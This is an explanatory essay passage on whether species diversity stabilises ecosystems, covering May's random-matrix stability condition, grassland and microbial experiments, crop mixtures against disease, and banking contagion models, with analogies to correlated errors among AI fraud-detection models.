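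The high error correlations among today's leading models don't show that training on one another's outputs makes models fail alike, since shared web data, similar training methods and hard questions could also produce them. A researcher could isolate the effect by training several copies of one model, each on answers from a different provider's model, training another copy on human answers to the same questions, and comparing each copy's errors with those of every model that supplied answers.

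## Why adding species can make an ecosystem less stable

Two fraud models that never affect each other fail together only because they share a weakness or an input. Species also eat each other, compete for food and sometimes help each other, so a change in one population can spread to the rest. Ecologists have argued since the 1950s about whether having more species, and more links between them, helps or hinders an ecosystem's recovery from a disturbance.

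### The case for complexity

The belief that complexity makes ecosystems stable goes back at least to 1880, according to Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*. Two ecologists made the best-known arguments for it in the 1950s. One of them, Charles Elton, relied mainly on observation. According to *The diversity–stability debate* (McCann, 2000), Elton observed that foreign species most often invade farmland, where people have removed most other species, and that outbreaks of plant-eating insects are common in northern forests but unheard of in diverse tropical ones. He gave six reasons in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958). The first was that mathematical models of one predator species and one prey species fluctuate drastically even without an outside shock.

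Comparing farmland with wild land, or northern forests with tropical ones, can't isolate the effect of complexity, because farmers also plough and fertilise their land and northern forests are colder. Fluctuations in a model of two species don't show that a model of fifty would fluctuate less.

MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, argued on theoretical grounds that an ecosystem should be more stable if energy can flow through it along more paths. Suppose mice become unusually common. If many kinds of predator eat them, each gets only a small share of the extra food, so no predator's numbers rise much. If mice become scarce, predators with other foods can switch to those, which protects both the predators and the remaining mice. MacArthur's measure of stability is the logarithm of the Hill–Shannon index that Hodel and West used for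 language models, with each path's share of the energy in place of each model's share. A single food chain scores 0, and the score rises as energy spreads over more paths.

MacArthur chose the measure partly because it rises with the number of links, so it can't be evidence that links stabilise an ecosystem. His model of energy flow also assumed that each population follows its food supply, so that predators never overeat and then starve. Populations always settle at steady sizes under that assumption. The model therefore left out the feedback between species that might make a complex web unstable.

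### Random systems on a computer

In 1970, Mark Gardner and W. Ross Ashby published simulations that included this feedback. They were interested in large systems of any kind, not just ecosystems. *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (Gardner, 1968), an earlier report on the same line of work, describes the method. A computer filled a table with random numbers between −1 and 1, each representing the effect of one part of the system on another, and set a chosen share of them to zero. Every part was stable by itself. The computer then tested whether the whole system would settle down after a disturbance.

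Gardner found that larger systems were stable only if a smaller share of the possible links existed. This table gives the share at which 75% of the systems were stable, and the average number of links acting on each part at that point:

| Parts in the system | Share of possible links | Links acting on each part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 26% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.4 |
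| 10 | 17% | 1.5 |

The change from stable to unstable also became more sudden as systems grew. With ten parts, almost every system was stable if fewer than about 15% of the possible links existed and unstable if more did.

In the last column of the table, the number of links per part hardly changes between four parts and ten, which suggests that the permitted share of links will keep falling as systems grow. Gardner guessed instead that the share might level off, perhaps at 10%. Two years after Gardner and Ashby's paper, Robert May, a physicist who had become interested in ecology, found a formula that explains why the share falls.

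### May's condition, step by step

Suppose S species live together at an equilibrium, where every population stays constant. Let zᵢ be the amount by which species i is above or below its equilibrium level. After a small disturbance, the rate at which zᵢ changes is approximately a weighted sum of all the deviations:

dzᵢ/dt = Mᵢ₁z₁ + Mᵢ₂z₂ + …, with one term for each species.

The community matrix M is the table of these weights. Mᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i, which is positive if j is food for i and negative if j eats i. In May's model, each species' effect on itself, the diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ, is −d, where d is the strength of self-regulation. An example of self-regulation is that overcrowding can lower a population's birth rate until its numbers return to normal. With d = 1, the deviation of a species that lives alone shrinks by 63% in each unit of time.

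Two species are enough to show how interactions can prevent recovery. Suppose d = 1 and each species helps the other with strength a:

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + a·z₂ and dz₂/dt = −z₂ + a·z₁.

If both populations start one unit too high, their deviations stay equal and change at the rate a − 1, so they shrink toward zero if a is below 1 and grow if a is above 1. If one population starts one unit too high and the other starts one unit too low, both deviations shrink at the rate 1 + a.

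The eigenvalues of this matrix are a − 1 and −1 − a. Each is the growth rate of a disturbance that changes in size while the ratio between the two species' deviations from equilibrium stays fixed. Any other disturbance is a combination of these two, so the system recovers from every small disturbance only if both eigenvalues are negative.

A matrix for S species has S eigenvalues. Some may be complex numbers, which correspond to disturbances that oscillate. The real part gives the rate at which the oscillation grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives its frequency. An equilibrium is locally stable, meaning the ecosystem returns to it after a small disturbance, if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

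Measuring every entry is rarely possible, since 100 species have 9,900 possible effects on one another. *Complex systems in ecology* (Akjouj et al., 2024) explains that theorists therefore often draw the entries at random from a distribution with a few adjustable parameters. May used two parameters, the connectance C and the interaction strength s. C is the probability that one species affects another, and s is the standard deviation of the effects that do exist, whose mean is zero.

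Each species then has about SC others acting on it. Suppose a disturbance moves each of these by about one unit, some up and some down. Each one's effect has variance s². The variances of independent effects add, so the total effect has variance SCs² and typical size s√(SC). The total grows with the square root of SC because positive and negative effects partly cancel.

This rough argument gives the right scale. The precise result comes from the circular law, which Chen, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Stability of Ecological Systems*, connect to May's condition. For a large random matrix with zeros on the diagonal, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc in the complex plane. The disc is centred on zero and has a radius of s√(SC). Putting −d in every diagonal entry subtracts d from every eigenvalue, which moves the whole disc to the left by d. The largest real part is then s√(SC) − d, so the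 system is almost certainly stable if

s√(SC) < d,

and almost certainly unstable if s√(SC) is greater than d.

For example, let d = 1, s = 0.5 and C = 0.1. The condition becomes 0.5√(0.1S) < 1, so the limit is S = 40, where about four other species act on each one. At 160 species, s√(SC) is 2 and the largest real part is 1, so some small disturbances would grow by a factor of 2.7 in each unit of time.

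Adding species destabilizes the ecosystem here because connectance (C) and interaction strength (s) stay the same, so each new species adds links to those already present. Going from 40 species to 80 would not reduce stability if connectance halved or interaction strength fell by about 30%. The number of species makes no difference if each species keeps the same number and strength of links.

The arrangement of links can also affect stability. Using Gardner and Ashby's simulations, May compared two kinds of system with 12 species and the same number of links. Almost none of the systems were stable when the links could connect any two species, but 35% were stable when the species formed three separate groups of four.

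### Why predator–prey links raise the limit

In May's random matrices, the sign of each effect is random, so among pairs of species that affect each other, half are predator and prey (one gains and the other loses), a quarter are mutualists (both gain), and a quarter are competitors (both lose). In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) calculated what happens to stability when the two effects in each pair always have opposite signs, as with predators and prey, or always have the same sign. They kept the average size of the effects the same and changed only how the effects were paired.

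The table gives the limits for d = 1, s = 0.5 and C = 0.1. The last column shows the largest number of species for which at least half of Allesina and Tang's simulated systems were stable.

| Pairs of species | Limit from the formula | Limit in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 302 | 314 |
| Random signs | 40 | 50 |
| Mixture of mutualists and competitors | 14 | 17 |

The two-species example helps explain the difference. If two mutualists help each other with strength 1.5, one eigenvalue is 0.5, so a disturbance can grow. An increase in the first species increases the second, which increases the first further. Two species that compete with strength 1.5 have the same eigenvalues. An increase in the first reduces the second, which then competes less with the first and lets it increase further.

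But if the first species eats the second, more predators lead to fewer prey, which in turn leads to fewer predators. The eigenvalues are −1 ± 1.5i. The two populations oscillate, but they return to equilibrium as fast as a species that lives alone. A stronger link would make them oscillate faster without slowing their recovery.

In a large system, pairing the effects in this way turns the disc of eigenvalues into an ellipse. If ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair, half the ellipse's width is s√(SC)(1 + ρ) and half its height is s√(SC)(1 − ρ). Only the width affects stability, because the height represents the speed of oscillation. The condition is therefore

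s√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d.

For predators and prey whose interaction strengths follow a normal distribution, ρ is about −0.64, which makes the ellipse 36% as wide as May's disc. Because the width grows with the square root of S, the limit on S rises by a factor of about 7.6. For the mixture of mutualists and competitors, ρ is about +0.64, which makes the ellipse 64% wider than the disc and lowers the limit to 14. If the two effects in every predator–prey pair were exactly equal and opposite, ρ would be −1 and there would be no limit.

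### When every interaction pushes the same way

In all three cases in the table, the average interaction is zero. Suppose instead that the average is a positive number m, so that a rise in one species tends to raise the others. If every population starts one unit too high, each species receives about SC pushes of average size m. These pushes all point in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and their total is about SCm.

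This produces one eigenvalue at about SCm − d, far to the right of the others if SCm is large. Allesina and Tang find that this eigenvalue determines the stability of large systems in which all interactions are mutualistic. *Eigenvalue Separation in Some Random Matrix Models* (Bassler, Forrester and Frankel, 2008) describes the same separation in random matrices where the two effects in each pair are equal. One eigenvalue separates from the rest when the mean passes a threshold, and the threshold falls as the matrix grows. A small shared tendency can therefore determine whether a large enough system is stable.

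Suppose two systems each have S = 40 species, with d = 1 and C = 0.1. In the first, the interactions have random signs, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s = 0.3. In the second, every interaction has the same strength, m = 0.3. The first system is stable because s√(SC) = 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, which is less than 1. The second is unstable because SCm = 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is greater than 1.

The gap widens as the number of species rises:

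| Species | Links acting on each species | Varied interactions, s√(SC) | Uniform reinforcement, SCm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 160 | 16 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The system with varied interactions stays stable up to about 111 species, but the one with uniform reinforcement stays stable only up to about 34. Uniform interactions can therefore destabilise a system at fewer species than varied ones, even when the individual interactions are no stronger.

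Many real systems would have both a shared mean and random variation. The stability limit is SC = d/m for the shared mean and SC = d²/s² for the variation, so the mean causes instability first if m is greater than s²/d. With d = 1 and s = 0.3, this happens when the mean is above 0.09, which is less than a third of the typical random effect.

If the mean is negative, so that a rise in one species tends to lower the others, the separate eigenvalue moves left instead. A disturbance that raises every population at once then dies out faster, although other disturbances can still grow.

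### How far the theory applies to real ecosystems

McCann reports that Yodzis modeled real food webs, using records of which species eat which and plausible interaction strengths, and found them generally more stable than random ones. The feeding pattern alone doesn't seem to explain this. Allesina and Tang arranged predator–prey links in two patterns that ecologists often use to imitate real food webs, without adjusting the interaction strengths to match. With the settings used above, the limit in simulations fell from 314 species to 298 with one pattern and 149 with the other. They suggest that the combination of pattern and strength may stabilize food webs, for example if a predator with many kinds of prey has only a weak effect on each.

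Ecologists disagree about whether weak links stabilise food webs. McCann argues that they do, by damping the strong, potentially destabilising links between predators and their prey. Allesina and Tang find that a large share of weak links makes predator–prey systems less stable, but they keep s constant, so a system with more weak links must also have some stronger ones. Making every link weaker would lower s and increase stability in both accounts.

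Other realistic features can make an ecosystem more or less stable. Chen and colleagues review research in which movement between habitats usually increased stability, while delays in species' responses reduced it. Dividing a system into groups increased stability moderately if the groups were of similar size and the average interaction was negative. In another study they review, models of real food webs were stable only if most species strongly regulated themselves. Real ecosystems may not follow any general rule linking complexity to stability. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) found no relationship between the two in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*.

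*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) proposes testing particular systems instead of random ones. One test averages the effects that each pair of species have on each other. If a predator gains 0.5 from its prey and the prey loses 0.4, the average is 0.05. The equilibrium is stable if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these averages is smaller than the weakest self-regulation of any species. A system with strong links can pass this test if the two effects in each pair nearly cancel. But if the imbalances are random, their combined effect also grows with the number of links, so the test identifies systems that escape May's limit, but the limit still applies to the rest.

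A more basic objection is that d and s may change as species join. The community matrix describes the system near its equilibrium, and the equilibrium itself shifts when there are more species. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, show that this can reverse May's conclusion. In one version of their model, N identical competitors have populations xᵢ that change at the rate

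dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ − μ·xᵢ^1.5·(sum of the other populations),

where μ is the strength of competition. Each population would grow in proportion to its size if it were alone, but the harm it suffers from competitors rises faster than its size. At equilibrium, the self-regulation d works out at 0.5 whatever the number of species. The effect of each species on each other one is −1/(N − 1), which becomes weaker as N rises because all the populations are smaller.

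The hardest disturbance to correct is one in which some species rise while others fall. It grows at the rate 1/(N − 1) − 0.5, where N is the number of species. The rate is +0.5 with two species, which makes the equilibrium unstable, and about −0.17 with four, which makes it stable. Adding species therefore makes this system more stable, without any special pattern of links.

Mazzarisi and Smerlak find similar behaviour when the strength of competition varies at random. Complexity stabilises the system only if the harm from competitors rises faster with a population's size than the population's own growth does. If growth rises faster, complexity destabilises the system, as in May's model. Their results cover only competitive systems, and stability disappears if the growth and competition rules differ too much between species. The model shows that May's conclusion isn't mathematically necessary,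 but it doesn't show that most real ecosystems become more stable as they gain species.

Local stability is also a narrow notion because, as *Conditional Random Matrix Ensembles and the Stability of Dynamical Systems* (2015) points out, the eigenvalues of most realistic models describe only what happens close to the equilibrium. An ecosystem that recovers from a slightly dry summer might still collapse after a severe drought. Conversely, predator and prey populations can rise and fall indefinitely around an unstable equilibrium without either dying out. McCann describes a plankton model in which such fluctuations let many competing species survive on a few resources, while the total amount of plankton varies little.

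Stable ecosystems can also differ greatly in how long they take to recover. In the example with d = 1, s = 0.5 and C = 0.1, May's formula implies that the slowest-fading disturbance halves in about 1.4 units of time with 10 species, but takes about 13.5 with 36. Both systems are stable, but the larger one may be disturbed again long before it has recovered. Field ecologists rarely measure eigenvalues. They usually measure how much populations, or their total mass, vary over time, and a diverse ecosystem can have a steady total even if its individual populations fluctuate widely.

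## What ecological data show about diversity and stability

Some of the longest field records on this question come from Cedar Creek, a research area in Minnesota. *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity* (Tilman, 1999) reviews a study of 207 grassland plots there that went through a severe drought in 1988. Plots with more plant species kept more of their biomass (the dry weight of living plants above ground) during the drought, and their total biomass varied less from year to year.

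The researchers varied the number of species indirectly, by adding nitrogen to the plots at different rates, which also changed the soil. The result held when Tilman allowed statistically for up to 20 other factors, but he accepts that a study without direct control of diversity is always open to other explanations.

In a second experiment, Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, controlled diversity directly. They sowed 168 plots, each nine metres by nine, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species drawn at random from 18 prairie perennials. Because the draws were random, each species' average share of the seed was the same at every level of diversity. They weeded the plots several times a year to keep other species out. Every August from 1996 to 2005, they cut, dried and weighed strips of vegetation from each plot.

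Stability here is a plot's mean biomass divided by its standard deviation over the years, after removing any long-term trend. Plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than plots with one. If the biomass of a single-species plot typically strayed 30% from its mean, that of a 16-species plot would stray about 18%. But the more species a plot contained, the more each one's biomass fluctuated relative to its own mean.

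### Why the total is steadier than its parts

In *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology*, Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998) argue that the total across species is almost inevitably steadier with more species. Fluctuations in different species partly cancel in the total, even if the species hardly affect one another.

How much species' fluctuations cancel out depends on how those fluctuations change with abundance. Ecologists often find that the variance of a species' biomass is proportional to mᶻ, where m is its mean biomass and z is usually between 1 and 2. In the 168 plots, z was 1.6. Suppose one species fills a plot, and then two similar species share it equally. Each now has half the biomass and 0.5^1.6, or 33%, of the original variance. If they fluctuate independently, the variance of the total is 66% of what it was, so its standard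 deviation falls by 19% while its mean stays the same. Each species' standard deviation falls to 57% of the original, but its mean falls to 50%, so each species fluctuates 15% more relative to its mean.

Going from one species to N equally common, independent species multiplies the stability of the total by N^((z − 1)/2) and the stability of each species by N^(z/2 − 1). For 16 species and z = 1.6, these factors are 2.3 and 0.57. The real plots with 16 species were only 1.7 times as stable as those with one, which is what the first formula gives for about six species. Real species are not equally common, and they all experience the same weather.

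From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species also averaged 180% more biomass than plots with one. A larger mean increases stability as long as the fluctuations grow by a smaller percentage than the mean does. Tilman and colleagues attribute the stability of their diverse plots to both averaging and this extra growth.

### Different responses to the same weather

The insurance hypothesis, which Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau proposed in 1999, concerns changes that affect every species at once. If species respond differently, some will do well in conditions that harm others. During the 1988 drought, for example, some species at Cedar Creek became more abundant than they had ever been, while others declined.

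Suppose a plot of grass A yields 130 grams per square metre in a wet year and 70 in a dry one. A farmer replaces half of it with grass B, which also yields 100 on average. If B responds to rain as A does, the mixed plot still yields 130 in a wet year and 70 in a dry one. If B yields 100 whatever the weather, the mixed plot yields 115 and 85. If B yields 70 in a wet year and 130 in a dry one, the mixed plot yields 100 every year. The mixed plot has two species in all three cases, but its yield is steadier only when they respond differently to rain.

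For S equally common species whose responses to the weather are equally strong, let ρ be the average correlation between two species' responses. The share of the weather's effect, measured as variance, that remains in the total is

φ = [1 + (S − 1)ρ] / S.

This is the formula for averaging the errors of several AI models, with species in place of models. If each of ten species typically varies by 30%, their total varies by 9.5% when ρ is 0, 22% when it is 0.5, and 30% when it is 1.

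Many ecologists have also credited competition with steadying the total, because when one species declines, its competitors can use the light and water it leaves. Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, argue that competition usually does the reverse. In their model, species that are identical except in their responses to the weather have a total biomass B that varies according to

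CV² = (φ·σₑ² + σ_d²/B) / [r(2 − r)].

CV is the standard deviation of the total divided by its mean. The first term in the numerator is the effect of weather, which causes variance σₑ² in one species' growth. The second is the effect of chance births and deaths, which matter less when there is more biomass. The growth rate r determines how quickly the total recovers. Competition affects CV in this formula only by reducing B, which makes the total more variable.

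Loreau and de Mazancourt illustrate this with a simulation of two species. Without competition, the two populations fluctuated almost independently, and the total varied by 2.8%. With strong competition, the populations tended to move in opposite directions (correlation −0.74), but each fluctuated so much more that the total varied by 4.3%. Opposite movement alone therefore doesn't show that two species are stabilising each other.

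Competition can, however, steady the total if one species grows much faster than the other, or if a stable species comes to dominate an unstable one. In simulations where the species differed in every respect, weak competition among a few species often helped, but stronger competition among more species usually made the total less stable.

### Food webs and bottles of bacteria

The grassland experiments varied the number of species but not the strength of their interactions, so they don't test whether complexity itself destabilises an ecosystem. Jacquet and colleagues found no link between complexity and stability in 116 real food webs from seas, fresh water and land. Their data came from Ecopath, a modelling method used mostly to manage fisheries, which records the diet, biomass and growth rate of each species or group of species. They converted these records into community matrices and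 calculated how much self-regulation each web would need to be stable. Webs with more species, more links or more varied interaction strengths did not need more self-regulation.

They then altered the webs to find out why. In one test, they kept the number of species, the share of possible links present and the spread of interaction strengths, but replaced the real mix of many weak links and a few strong ones with strengths that followed a bell curve. More complex webs were now less stable, and complexity accounted for 64% of the differences in stability. In another test, they removed the correlation between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator, and complexity accounted for 20% of the differences.

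These results support McCann's view that weak links stabilise food webs. Allesina and Tang had found the opposite for large random webs of predators and prey. Theory for very large webs may not apply to the real webs, because they had only 6 to 54 members and, in some of them, a group of two to five species largely determined the result.

Jacquet and colleagues had no measurements of self-regulation, although adding a plausible amount did not change the result. Ecopath also assumes that each ecosystem is in balance and often lumps plankton and invertebrates into broad groups. The sample can't include ecosystems that have already collapsed, so the study may underestimate how often complexity is harmful. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*, a newer study of marine food webs, notes that researchers have found both positive and negative correlations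 between the number of groups in a web and its stability.

With bacteria, researchers can build communities instead of sampling those that have survived. MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* describes a 2022 experiment in which Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues mixed 2 to 48 species of bacteria. They strengthened the interactions between species by adding food, which made the populations larger and could also change their surroundings, for example by making them more acidic.

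With few species and weak interactions, all the species survived at steady levels. When the researchers increased either the number of species or the strength of interactions, some species died out but the rest remained steady. With further increases, the populations fluctuated persistently. This agrees with May's prediction. But the fluctuating communities tended to keep a larger share of their species than the steady communities that had lost some.

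The bacteria and the food webs may differ because their communities formed differently. Hu and colleagues combined species with no shared history as a community, which is close to the random systems that May studied. Natural food webs contain species that have persisted together, and their links follow patterns that random systems lack, such as many weak interactions.

### When diversity improves one kind of stability and harms another

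Pennekamp, Pontarp and colleagues (2018), in *Biodiversity increases and decreases ecosystem stability*, measured two kinds of stability in the same communities. They put one to six species of bacteria-eating ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, in each of 690 bottles. They kept each bottle at one of six temperatures from 15 to 25°C and calculated its total biomass from microscope videos.

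At every temperature, bottles with more species had steadier total biomass over time. But they also lost more biomass for each degree of warming, both in absolute terms and as a proportion of their total. The researchers think this happened because the species responded too similarly to heat. Most either declined in warmer water or were unaffected by it, so few could take over as others declined. At a constant temperature, having more species still steadied the total because it increased biomass and averaged out the species' fluctuations.

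Among bottles with the same number of species, those with the steadier total also tended to resist warming better. Choosing the right species could therefore improve both kinds of stability, while adding species improved one and worsened the other. *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* describes a newer experiment with five species of diatoms, a type of algae, in water that warmed gradually, fluctuated in temperature or did both. The choice of species mainly determined whether four-species communities did better or worse than those kept at a constant temperature.

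A trade-off like the one in the ciliates seems to be uncommon, or at least rarely reported. Pennekamp and colleagues collected 30 comparisons between two kinds of stability from experiments that changed diversity. The two kinds rose or fell together in seven comparisons, moved in opposite directions in three, and showed no relationship in the other 20. Tilman and colleagues discuss another case, in which researchers imposed an eight-week drought on grassland. Diverse plots lost the same proportion of their biomass as less diverse plots, although their biomass had been steadier over the four years before the drought.

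### Crops that share a weakness

Disease gives the clearest evidence against monoculture. In 1970, southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop. Farmers had bought many hybrids from many seed companies, but more than three-quarters of the crop carried the same inherited trait, known as Texas cytoplasm. The trait stopped plants from producing pollen, which saved companies the cost of removing the male flowers by hand when they bred hybrids, but it also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. A farmer who had switched seed companies would probably have bought a different hybrid with the same weakness, much as a bank that switches vendors may get another product built on the same base model.

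In *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000), Fan, Mundt and colleagues tested the remedy on working farms in Yunnan, China. The main disease there was rice blast, also caused by a fungus. Farmers had been spraying their glutinous (sticky) rice with fungicide three to eight times a season, according to *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China*. In the trial, farmers planted a mixture of susceptible and resistant varieties in every rice field in five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. The researchers kept some plots of a single variety for comparison.

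When susceptible rice varieties grew in mixtures with resistant ones, their blast was 94% less severe and their yield 89% higher than when they grew alone. By the end of the second year, farmers had stopped spraying fungicide. Because these figures compare only susceptible plants, the benefit did not come simply from replacing vulnerable plants with resistant ones.

A mixture protects susceptible plants by putting resistant ones between them. If each infected plant in a field of one susceptible variety passes a fungus to three others, a single infected plant leads to 3⁵, or 243, new infections in the fifth round. If four plants in five are resistant and the spores land on plants at random, each infected plant infects only 0.6 others on average, and the expected number of new infections in the fifth round is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The outbreak dies out, although each susceptible plant is just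 as vulnerable as before.

Genetic differences may not explain the whole effect in Yunnan. Glutinous rice grows taller than the hybrid varieties, so in a mixture its grain heads stand in drier air, which suits the fungus less. In one set of measurements, the air around them was saturated at 8 a.m. on about 2 days in mixed fields, compared with 20 days in pure stands. ECHO, an organisation that advises small farmers, notes in its account of the trial that the taller plants may also have caught more light.

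The trial's result is also better than a farmer should usually expect. Across 38 publications on rice blast, mixing varieties reduced the odds of disease by 68% on average, with larger benefits for susceptible glutinous rice. Some combinations that the Yunnan researchers tried did not control the disease. Planting two varieties together does not block a strain of fungus that can infect both.

### How a steady total can hide a slow recovery

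The grassland results don't contradict May's theory, because weighing a plot doesn't reveal every disturbance in it. A simplified version of Loreau and de Mazancourt's model, without random weather, can show this. Suppose S identical species compete, and each one harms every other species b times as much as it harms itself, where b is below 1. If the total biomass is slightly too high or too low, the deviation shrinks at the rate r, however many species there are. But if some species are too common and others too rare, so that the total is right but the mixture is wrong, the deviation shrinks at the rate

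r(1 − b) / [1 + (S − 1)b].

With r = 1 per year and b = 0.5, a disturbance to total biomass halves in about eight months in both communities. A disturbance to the species' proportions halves in about two years with two species and about twelve years with 16. The 16-species community is therefore less stable in May's theory, where stability depends on the slowest recovery. An ecologist who weighed the whole plot would see both communities recover at the same speed. If the species also responded differently to weather, total biomass would be steadier in the 16-species plot.

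Natural lakes and seas may show a similar divide. *Relationships of temperature and biodiversity with stability of natural aquatic food webs* examined 19 webs of plankton. Webs with more species were less stable by a measure related to May's, the rate at which nearby states of a web converge, but their species' abundances varied less over time. Other measures of diversity gave a different pattern, and the researchers found no consistent effect of biodiversity overall.

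Resistance to disease depends on whether neighbouring plants have the same weakness, which neither the recovery rate nor the variance of the total reflects. A field of one variety could recover quickly from bad weather and produce a steady harvest for years until a fungus arrived that could infect every plant.

The five banks also have to decide which kind of stability they need. Their combined fraud losses are like the total biomass of a plot, and will be steadier if their models respond differently when fraudsters change tactics. A single bank's losses are like the biomass of one species, which can fluctuate widely even when the total is steady. A trick that gets past every bank's model is like the corn blight. Local stability matters once the models act on one another's decisions.

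## From ecosystems to banks to AI models

People build banks and AI models, unlike the grasslands and food webs that ecologists study. The best-known attempt to apply ecology to a built system is *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). Andrew Haldane, then an official at the Bank of England, and Robert May, the theorist whose condition shows how added species and links can make a random ecosystem unstable, wrote it after the financial crisis that began in 2007. They argue that regulators had tried to make each bank safe but had paid little attention to how banks affect one another.

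They accept that the two kinds of system differ. Today's ecosystems have survived a long process of selection, while the modern financial system is recent, and governments have shaped it by protecting banks they consider too big to fail.

According to Haldane and May, banks' reasonable efforts to reduce their own risks made the whole system more uniform before the crisis. Banks borrowed more from financial markets instead of depositors, bought similar complex credit products, and managed the resulting risks with the same statistical models.

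### When every bank spreads its risk in the same way

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that spreading risk can make each bank safer but make banks more likely to fail together. Suppose two banks each hold a different investment. Each investment is equally likely to end up worth anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than 10. Each bank then fails 10% of the time, and both fail 1% of the time.

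Now suppose the banks swap half of their investments, so that both hold the same mixture. Both banks then fail whenever the two investments are worth less than 20 in total. On a graph, all possible outcomes fill a square with an area of 10,000, and those where the banks fail fill a triangle with an area of 200, so both banks fail 2% of the time.

The swap helps in some cases and hurts in others. If the investments end up at 50 and 5, the swap saves the second bank, because each bank has 27.5. If they end up at 12 and 5, the swap makes the first bank fail along with the second, because each has 8.5.

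A smaller swap gives most of the benefit. The table uses formulas from *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020), which restates Wagner's model.

| Share of its investment that each bank swaps | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| One fifth | 3.1% | 1.25% |
| Half | 2% | 2% |

If a joint failure did no more harm than two separate ones, swapping half would be the best of these options. But a joint failure may do extra harm because depositors have no other bank to use. Swapping one fifth is better if that extra harm is greater than the harm from three single failures, and swapping nothing is better if it is greater than the harm from 55.

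The effect is larger with more banks. Haldane and May give a formula for N banks and N independent investments, each with a small chance ε of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds only that investment. If each bank holds a different investment, the probability that they all fail is εᴺ. If every bank holds equal shares of every investment, it is Nᴺεᴺ/N!. For five banks and ε = 0.1, sharing the investments lowers each bank's chance of failure from one in ten to about one in 3,800. But if one bank fails, all five do, and a joint failure is 26 times as likely as when the banks hold different investments.

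Cadenas and colleagues don't dispute Wagner's probabilities but object that banks and regulators usually judge risk by value at risk, the loss a bank has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding. Diversification usually lowers value at risk, so a regulator who relied on it would encourage banks to diversify. But Cadenas and colleagues' measure for the whole system adds the two banks' holdings together. An equal swap between the banks leaves that total unchanged, so the measure can't detect that joint failure has become twice as likely.

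*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes the resulting conflict between a bank, which wants to spread its own risks, and a regulator, who most wants to avoid many failures at once. A regulator could encourage banks to diversify differently from each other. If two banks each held a different two of four investments, each would fail 2% of the time, but both would fail together only 0.04% of the time. If both banks held all four, each would fail only 0.11% of the time, but they would always fail together.

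Banks that combine several AI models face the same conflict. Suppose three banks can choose from three fraud models, each of which independently misses 10% of frauds. If each bank uses a different model, all three banks miss the same fraud 0.1% of the time. If every bank runs all three models and follows the majority, each bank misses only 2.8% of frauds, but all three miss the same ones, so a fraud gets past all three banks 28 times as often.

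The banks could avoid this by holding a payment whenever any of the three models flags it. A fraud would then get past all the banks once in 1,000 cases, as it did when each bank used a different model. But if each model also wrongly flags 10% of honest payments, all three banks would hold the same 27% of honest payments. When each bank used its own model, only 0.1% of honest payments would be held by all three. Using several models inside each bank therefore doesn't replace having differences between banks.

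### How loans absorb and transmit losses

The banks in Wagner's example affect each other only through the assets they own, but real banks also lend to one another. Haldane and May use a simplified model from *Systemic risk* (May and Arinaminpathy, 2009) to explain how trouble at one bank reaches others. When a bank fails, its creditors share the loss, so each loses less if there are more of them. But a failing bank also sells its assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of similar assets at every other bank, and this effect grows as more banks fail. Banks that fear a shortage of cash may also call in their loans to other banks, which leads those banks to do the same. Haldane and May think falling prices almost surely matter more than losses on loans.

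Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, find that loans between banks can be enough to make a banking system "robust-yet-fragile", so that failures rarely spread but can spread extremely widely when they do. In a 2008 version of the paper, they simulated 1,000 banks. Each bank's loans to other banks made up 20% of its assets and were divided equally among its borrowers. Its capital, the amount by which its assets exceeded its debts, was 4% of its assets.

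When a borrower fails, the lender loses the whole loan. A bank with four borrowers therefore loses 5% of its assets if one fails, which is enough to make it fail. A bank with ten borrowers loses only 2% and survives, but it fails if three of its borrowers do.

For each average number of borrowers per bank, Gai and Kapadia generated 1,000 random networks, made one bank fail in each and counted how often more than 5% of the banks failed. This happened in about 80% of the networks when banks had three or four borrowers on average. With more than eight, it happened in at most five networks out of 1,000, but in those networks every bank failed. Extra links make it harder for the first failure to spread. Once several banks have failed, though, a bank with many borrowers has probably lent to more than one of them, so its losses add up.

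A long record of safety is therefore weak evidence that such a system is safe, because it may survive many shocks and then collapse when one of the same size hits a different bank. Gai and Kapadia suspect that real systems in rich countries are in this range, since crises of this kind are rare there and one study found that banks had about 15 links on average. But simulations using data on real loans gave mixed results, with less danger in the United States and Britain than in Germany and the Netherlands.

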